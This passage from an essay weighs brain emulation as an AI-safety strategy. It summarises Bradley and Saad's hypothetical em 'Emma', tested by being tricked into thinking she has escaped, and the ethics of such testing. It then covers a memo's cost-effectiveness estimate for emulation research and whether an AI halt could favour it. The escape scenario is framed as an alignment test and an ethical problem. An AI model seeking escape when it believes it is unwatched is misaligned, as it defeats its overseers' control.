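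Testing an em thoroughly might also be cruel. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical emulation, Emma, that a company builds in 2080 by combining scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is incoherent. The company adjusts her through millions of simulated years until she can think, then checks her values by tricking her into believing she has escaped. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, changes her and tries again. It also induces fear and anxiety until she stops having unwanted thoughts.

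Bradley and Saad don't present this as a forecast. They argue that the usual techniques for making AI safe would be gravely wrong if used on a being with human feelings. They raise the same problem for designed AI that merits moral concern. The problem is especially hard to avoid with ems, because the similarity to people that makes them seem trustworthy is also a reason to think they can suffer. A company could skip the harshest tests, but it would then know less about whether the em was safe.

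### What $100 million would buy

The 2026 memo also tries to calculate whether paying for emulation research before AGI would be worthwhile. It assumes that designed AI reaches general ability first. In that case, ems could reduce the danger only if governments halted further AI development long enough to build them, which the memo estimates would take about 12 months with AGI's help. Earlier research would be useful if it shortened that wait.

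Suppose AGI is five years away. The memo expects everyone working on emulation to save about one month by then. An extra $100 million would be about 30% of the total spending, so it gets credit for 0.3 months. Those nine days matter only if the halt collapses during them. If it lasts, the ems arrive anyway, and if it collapses sooner, they are too late with or without the money. For a halt with a constant monthly chance h of collapsing, the probability is about

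0.3 × h × e^(−12h)

This peaks at 0.9% when h is one in twelve. The memo lowers it to 0.3% because the timing will probably be less convenient.

It then gives a 10% chance that ems would be useful for safety at all, and a 10% chance that politics would permit a halt if they were. Finally, it assumes that having ems in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying everything together gives

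0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

So $100 million would reduce the risk by three in a million. The memo's author considers that poor value compared with other ways to reduce the same risk, but thinks a smaller grant might be worthwhile. The last column below adds a calculation that assumes the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive.

| Investment | Months saved | Reduction in risk | Cost per expected life saved |
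|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 | 1.5 in a million | About $800 |
| $100 million | 0.3 | 3 in a million | About $4,200 |
| $1 billion | 0.5 | 5 in a million | About $25,000 |

Rich countries routinely pay far more than $25,000 to save a life, for example through road safety rules. Taken literally, the estimate would make emulation research a bargain by that standard. "Poor value" is therefore a judgement about how a funder concerned with AI risk should choose between projects.

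The estimate is rough because several of its inputs are guesses. Giving ems a 50% chance of being useful and a halt a 30% chance of being possible would make the result 15 times higher. The calculation also leaves out Koene's scenario, in which AGI doesn't arrive soon and can't redo the early research in a few months. In that case, $100 million might bring emulation forward by much more than nine days. But the estimate also doesn't subtract any harm from speeding up AI or mistreating ems.

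The memo has attracted little debate. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, replied that it was correct and important and that emulation was a bad investment, but complained that almost nobody was reading the memo. A supporter could answer that emulation is easier to check than most work on AI safety, because biologists can compare an emulated mouse with a real one, while there is no agreed test for whether a designed AI's values are good. That reply would be strong if tests on mice also caught the errors that matter in people, but they can't show, for example, whether an emulated person would keep promises.

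### Preferring emulation and predicting it

The safety argument is about what people should build, so it isn't evidence of what they will build first. Even if ems were certain to be kind and designed AI certain to be dangerous, scanning a brain would take just as long. Someone who fully accepts the argument has no reason to think emulation is more likely to come first, unless they also expect the argument to persuade people with money or power.

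Money alone probably wouldn't put emulation ahead of other routes to AGI soon. According to the memo, a billion dollars is 10 to 50 times what the field now spends in a year, but it would probably have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away, because laboratories would need years to hire and train people. A long, enforced ban on more advanced AI could put emulation ahead. In Bradley and Saad's story, disasters in the late 2030s lead governments to impose such a ban, and as a result emulation has become the most promising route to AGI by 2080. Forecasting that outcome would require evidence that governments could agree on a ban, enforce it for decades and exempt emulation research.
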